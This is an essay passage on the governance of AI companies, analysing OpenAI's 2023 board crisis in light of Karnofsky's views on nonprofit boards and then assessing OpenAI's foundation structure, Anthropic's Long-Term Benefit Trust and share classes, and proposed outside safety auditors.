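The finding about safety conflicts less with the directors' accounts than it seems to, because a director can conclude that the CEO's reports on safety are unreliable even without objecting to a particular product.

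OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders can't tell which allegations the lawyers investigated or believed. Altman told the New Yorker he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. Someone with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said the doubts might justify another investigation.

The trial didn't resolve the matter either, because it was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, not whether the board was right to fire Altman. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

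### Could the board learn anything without the CEO?

The directors' public accounts don't suggest that they used Karnofsky's essay as a guide, but their experience still tests his argument. It fits well with his complaint about information, because the board depended on the CEO for news and missed both the launch of ChatGPT and a lapse in OpenAI's safety procedures.

McCauley's encounter after the board meeting is a good argument for a staff liaison. An employee knew something important and was willing to tell a director, but the information reached her by luck. If a director had regularly spoken with staff in confidence, the board might have heard about India sooner and learned of Murati's and Sutskever's concerns before they had built up for a year.

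The case fits less well with Karnofsky's warning about putting employees on the board. Altman, the CEO, held half the seats together with Brockman and Sutskever, who both reported to him. But Sutskever's job gave him the evidence that the outsiders lacked. He also had the most to lose by sharing it, and he changed sides within three days. An employee director can bring information that no outsider would find, but their vote may be unreliable once the whole staff is angry.

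### Were the directors willing to create conflict?

The four directors were willing to remove a celebrated CEO at the height of the company's success, so they passed the half of Karnofsky's test that he thinks most boards would fail. The other half is whether removing him was good for the mission. The evidence can't settle that, because the answer depends on how OpenAI would have developed under someone else and how much of its staff would have stayed.

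An earlier dispute on the same board shows that a lone objection can have little effect and may not be recorded. When OpenAI was creating its capped-profit company, Karnofsky, then a director, argued that the deal seriously undervalued the nonprofit. The New Yorker reported that notes from the time record him voting against it. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might prompt an investigation of the new structure, and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. The deal went ahead despite his objection.

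### Who controlled the seats?

Karnofsky says a board must control its own membership, and the events at OpenAI strongly support him. Four directors could not have dismissed Altman when the board had nine members, but they could after three departures in 2023 reduced it to six. Sutskever said in a deposition that he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

The vote count could also have favoured Altman. In October 2023, Toner and two colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI's signals about safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told colleagues that criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight", and began approaching other directors about replacing her. If she had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats. When the other directors compared what he had told them, some concluded that he had misrepresented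 their views to one another. Someone familiar with Altman's side said he admits he was "ham-fisted" but denies trying to manipulate the board.

The directors also found out that others had a claim to their main power, the power to remove the CEO. When Altman became CEO, he told Brockman and Sutskever that he would step down if both of them ever asked him to. All three men confirm the pact, though Brockman calls it informal and Altman disputes the New Yorker's description of it. Later directors were alarmed to learn that their CEO had in effect appointed a shadow board of two people who worked for him.

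### Was there a yellow light?

Hoffman's yellow light needs a deadline and agreed exit conditions. The directors said they had followed a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale said they acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry. They may have agreed on exit conditions in private, but if they did, nobody has made those conditions public.

The directors had reason to hurry, because they thought Altman would use any delay to undermine them if he learned of their doubts. A yellow light doesn't require telling the CEO, but it's hard to interview senior staff for three months without the CEO noticing. The framework works best with a CEO who will accept the board's verdict. It gives little guidance to a board that doubts the CEO's honesty and fears it will lose its majority if the CEO gets any warning.

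LessWrong readers argued at the time about what else the board could have done. One doubted that a boss who can fire someone has no milder options. The four directors could have taken Altman off the board and kept him as CEO, or appointed sympathetic directors to the vacant seats. Another reader replied that Altman would still have run the company and kept trying to take over the board. A third thought the four should have presented their case at a meeting of all six directors and listened to Altman's answer. That would have been fairer and looked better, but it might have lost them a vote.

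### Did the board prepare for the consequences?

The board prepared poorly. Its complaints had come partly from senior executives, so it had some reason to expect their support. But Murati had not committed to running OpenAI without Altman, and she soon wanted him back. During the crisis, Altman asked her by text whether things were going well or badly, and she answered "Sam this is very bad", according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

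Karnofsky's essay would have helped OpenAI's board only a little. A board that took his warning about the risk of collapse seriously would have asked whether firing the CEO might cause one. But his advice is mostly about how to know when a CEO should go. He doesn't tell directors to do what OpenAI's board needed to do before the vote, which was to find a successor who had agreed to stay, prepare an explanation for staff, and find out what the main investor would do.

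### Formal and effective power

People discussing the crisis seem to have rarely cited Karnofsky's essay. The clearest example is a short LessWrong review that called the essay relevant in 2023 because of "a certain board-related brouhaha". The reviewer is the same reader who thought directors have little real power beyond choosing a successor when a CEO leaves. David Manheim's later post about his own nonprofit treats the essay as practical advice, not as commentary on OpenAI.

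In November 2023, just after the two sides reached their deal, Mowshowitz made a similar but less dismissive argument in a post about the fight over the board. He said a board's only real powers are to hire or fire the CEO and to choose its own members. It can use the threat of firing to influence other decisions, but firing a CEO is so disruptive that the CEO may bet the board won't do it. A clever CEO can also make a firing more disruptive in advance, for instance by hiring people who are personally loyal.

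The two arguments help explain how a valid vote could fail. Four of six directors were enough to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that they had the authority. But for the decision to last, they also needed employees to keep working, Microsoft to keep cooperating, and a capable person to take over. Microsoft had offered to hire the employees, so they could leave without being out of work or losing their colleagues. Many also had money at stake, because the firing endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A CEO has more leverage than the organisation once most of the staff will leave too and a rich partner will hire them.

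The aftermath of Altman's firing complicates Karnofsky's claim that nonprofit directors answer to nobody outside the board. Nobody outside OpenAI's board could vote its members out, yet employees and Microsoft forced three of them to leave in less than a week. But the employees and Microsoft had a large financial interest in the company, so their judgment of the board might not match what was good for the mission.

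The board's formal power still gave it leverage. A nonprofit board can decide that its mission is better served by letting the organisation collapse than by keeping the wrong person in charge, and Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Altman couldn't legally return unless the directors agreed, and they used this in negotiations to keep him and Brockman off the new board, keep D'Angelo on it, and secure the promise of an investigation. Altman got his board seat back in March 2024, on the day OpenAI announced the investigation's results.

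## Do newer AI company structures solve the problem?

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal last. Since then, OpenAI has restructured under pressure from two state governments, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public while leaving an outside trust in control of most board seats.

Before the firing, Karnofsky was already asking how such companies should be run. In "Ideal governance", published in April 2022, he asked, partly with AI companies in mind, what rules an organisation should adopt if it could start from scratch, and complained that hardly anyone studied the question. In February 2023, in "What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century", he urged them to prepare their governance, employees and investors for decisions that would cost money but help avoid a catastrophe. In 2024 he argued for "if-then commitments",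 which give directors something definite to check. A company promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, it will have specified protections in place, and that it will delay the model if it doesn't.

These pieces focus more on what governance should achieve than on who should have the final say. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, left the design to others. His essay on boards can still be used to test their designs by asking who can remove the overseers, what they know, what they are responsible for, and whether they can act when others resist.

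### OpenAI's foundation and its company

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, insisted on major changes before allowing a restructuring in October 2025.

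Under the new structure, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and owns 26% of it. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, explained the terms in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, a podcast recorded that November. The foundation's board can remove the company's directors by an ordinary vote, while shareholders need two-thirds of the votes. Whitmer understood that shareholders could remove at most a third of the board in a year. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, it would need the support of about 90% of the other shares.

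The attorneys general also obtained these conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. On everything else they may balance it against profit.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model.
- The attorneys general can meet the foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.
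- OpenAI keeps its charter, including a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead.

Nobody outside the foundation elects its directors, so the accountability gap Karnofsky described remains. But the attorneys general can now sue OpenAI if it breaks specific promises. Proving a broken promise is probably easier than proving that a charity's directors didn't pay enough attention. Whitmer thought that shareholders who cared about the mission might also sue the company for putting profit ahead of safety, though he knew of no reported case of shareholders enforcing a public benefit corporation's mission that way.

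### Would the safety committee stop a release?

An internal group advises OpenAI's CEO, or a designated substitute, who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), the foundation's committee can overrule that decision even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Whitmer thought the committee could arguably decide for itself what counts as a safety matter.

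This power should be easier to use than the one that failed in 2023. A committee that delays a model doesn't need to have a successor ready, and it doesn't ask employees to choose between the board and a popular boss. The delay could still cost the company and its investors billions of dollars.

When 80,000 Hours recorded the interview, the committee had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who specialises in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony. Whitmer thought this was quite a good team, but said that leaving them to do the job without staff would be "a big failure mode". An agreement between the foundation and the company should let the committee use the company's employees, models and computing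 power, though OpenAI hadn't published its terms. But without its own staff, the committee would still be learning about the company from people who work for Altman.

The two boards also had nearly the same members. Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't sit on the company's board, and he could attend its meetings as an observer and see its papers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is also a non-voting observer at the company.

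Shared directors know what the company is doing, and a company they also run can't easily ignore them. But they have to switch between two sets of duties, sometimes in the same week. Whitmer would have preferred an overlap of about two people. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Some directors also have outside interests. Bret Taylor, who joined the board in the deal that ended the 2023 crisis, has an AI startup that sells access to models from developers including OpenAI.

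Whitmer thought the deal was far better than the December 2024 plan and arguably better than the situation before it, when it was unclear whether the attorneys general were paying attention. But he called it a bad deal compared with what OpenAI had promised to be. The nonprofit had lost its exclusive claim on artificial general intelligence, which the company can now sell like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032.

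One listener defended the arrangement, arguing that the nonprofit used to have complete control on paper, yet OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years. The listener thought directors might take a narrower power more seriously if everyone had agreed to it and regulators were watching. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, added that investors might not have invested hundreds of billions of dollars under the old terms, and that a company that falls behind can't make the leading models safer. Whitmer found this reasonable, but said OpenAI hadn't seemed to have much trouble raising money before.

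### Who oversees Anthropic?

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Instead, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose power to elect directors would grow in stages.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees have since chosen their fellow trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. A nonprofit board that picks its own members works in much the same way. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview with Stokel-Walker.

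By late October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become an Anthropic executive, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, even without owning any shares, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he was a lenient overseer.

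The Trust can't dismiss the CEO. It can only elect and remove some of the company's directors, who can vote on the CEO with the rest of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the company's share-offering documents, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted a new CEO would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen, or replace them with people who agreed. They would then face the same questions OpenAI's board faced about employees, business partners and a successor.

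They would also need to keep their seats filled. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust had the right to a board majority, but in early October it had only three of the board's six directors because it hadn't replaced one who resigned in May. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. If the board split evenly, Dario Amodei, as CEO, could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

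The trustees have better access to information than many nonprofit directors. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and the company must tell them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Karnofsky wanted boards to watch for this kind of transfer. It is less clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier said he hadn't seen anything in the offering documents that explicitly required managers to defer to the board.

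### Can stockholders overrule the Trust?

The Trust's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that outsiders could not judge the Trust without knowing how large that majority had to be. If Amazon and Google held enough shares, a few profit-minded investors might be able to abolish it. The threat alone could keep trustees from doing anything stockholders disliked. He suspected Anthropic kept the agreement private because its terms were weak.

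One commenter replied that "powerless" was a huge overstatement. They argued that powers with legal and political limits are still powers, and that Anthropic's statements ruled out the most worrying possibility, that a simple majority of stockholders could override the trustees. Another asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The first commenter said no, because the firing could have worked in slightly different circumstances and because bettors on prediction markets had doubted for days that Altman would return. A third commenter answered that this showed only how little the bettors knew.

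Someone else suggested the opposite of what Stein-Perlman suspected: the terms might be strong, and Anthropic might be keeping quiet to avoid frightening investors who remembered the chaos at OpenAI. Both explanations fit the silence, which is a good reason to want the documents. On 22 October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, reported that the Trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic still hadn't disclosed.

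### What did going public change?

Four days later, Anthropic filed its plans for a public share offering, which took place in November. The company now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
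| A | The public, the co-founders and others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The co-founders gained the most. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two directors and outside investors elected one. The founders' single Class F share now decides all three seats, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the Class A vote. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

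Public investors got almost no say, so they can't supply the accountability Karnofsky finds missing in nonprofits. They can complain or sell their shares, but the founders can outvote all of them together. Anthropic is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from some requirements for independent directors.

The offering also changed who could overrule the Trust. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now do so if the employees support them. Stein-Perlman had worried about Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering but have no general vote. The new arrangement could be worse for a trustee who doubts the CEO, Dario Amodei, because he is one of the founders. Employees may also side with him firmly, as OpenAI's did with their CEO in 2023.

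### Will the overseers do too little or too much?

Legal scholars have mostly worried that bodies like these will do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how public companies lose their principles. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but sells anyway, knowing that one vote won't decide the outcome. Expecting this, managers who want to keep their jobs start polluting before any bidder turns up.

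The founders' share protects Anthropic against that kind of takeover. But the chapter, written before both companies adopted their current structures, argues that limiting shareholders' power solves the wrong problem, because the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", indispensable employees and suppliers who also own part of the company. At OpenAI, they brought Altman back without needing any board votes.

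Anthropic depends on such suppliers too. Zinner counted seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the public offering, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but suppliers' contracts set the conditions for some of Anthropic's financing and specify what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner pointed out that these contract rights aren't evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

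The Harvard chapter also discusses who would hold the trustees to account. Anthropic's lawyers had said that the company and some large stockholders could sue to enforce the Trust's terms. These parties might well sue a trustee who damaged the business, but would have little reason to sue one who let it make money unsafely.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, writes that a company might behave unsafely because its managers care more about something else or because they fail to notice the danger. Outside overseers with no financial stake help with the first problem, but they may be worse than insiders at noticing danger because they know less about the technology. Even overseers who share the public's interests exactly may give in if the alternative is watching the company fail. Weiss adds that unusual structures may make it harder for responsible companies to attract the money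 and talent they need, and he advises governments to look at who really has power in each company before relying on its formal rules. His point about knowledge is close to Karnofsky's complaint about engagement, and it applies to the Trust and to OpenAI's safety committee.

Fried and Reiter raise the opposite worry in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. After boycotts, lawsuits and the loss of billions in market value, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The directors had hurt the investors and ensured the outcome they were trying to prevent. Fried and Reiter think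 OpenAI's board did something similar in 2023, when it nearly destroyed the business and may have left the company less safe.

They conclude that OpenAI's restructuring barely reduces this risk, because the foundation still appoints every director and can block the company on safety. They think Anthropic is much less likely to have such a crisis, since a large majority of its stockholders can abolish the Trust and remove its directors. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to discourage trustees from going too far.

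Two companies are a small sample, and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disputes with Unilever in private for about twenty years before the disaster. But the comparison shows a trade-off between accountability and protection from investors. The kill switch reassures Fried and Reiter but alarmed Stein-Perlman, because it makes the trustees accountable to stockholders, who are likely to object most when the trustees put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's foundation is better protected from investors, so the public depends more on its directors' judgment, and neither company has found a way to make its overseers answer to the people they are supposed to protect.

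### Could outside auditors tell boards what they need to know?

The companies may find it easier to keep their overseers better informed. An outside auditor with access to models, records and staff could tell directors things that the CEO has left out or doesn't know. An auditor who checked whether required safety reviews had happened could have told OpenAI's directors about Microsoft's early release in India before they learned of it by chance.

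On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

How much auditors help a board will depend on whom they work for. If the CEO chooses them, decides what they examine and reads their report first, the audit will be another source of information that the CEO controls. An auditor hired by OpenAI's safety committee could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff. At Anthropic, the trustees as well as the board would need to see the findings, because the trustees have to judge whether the directors they elected are doing their job.
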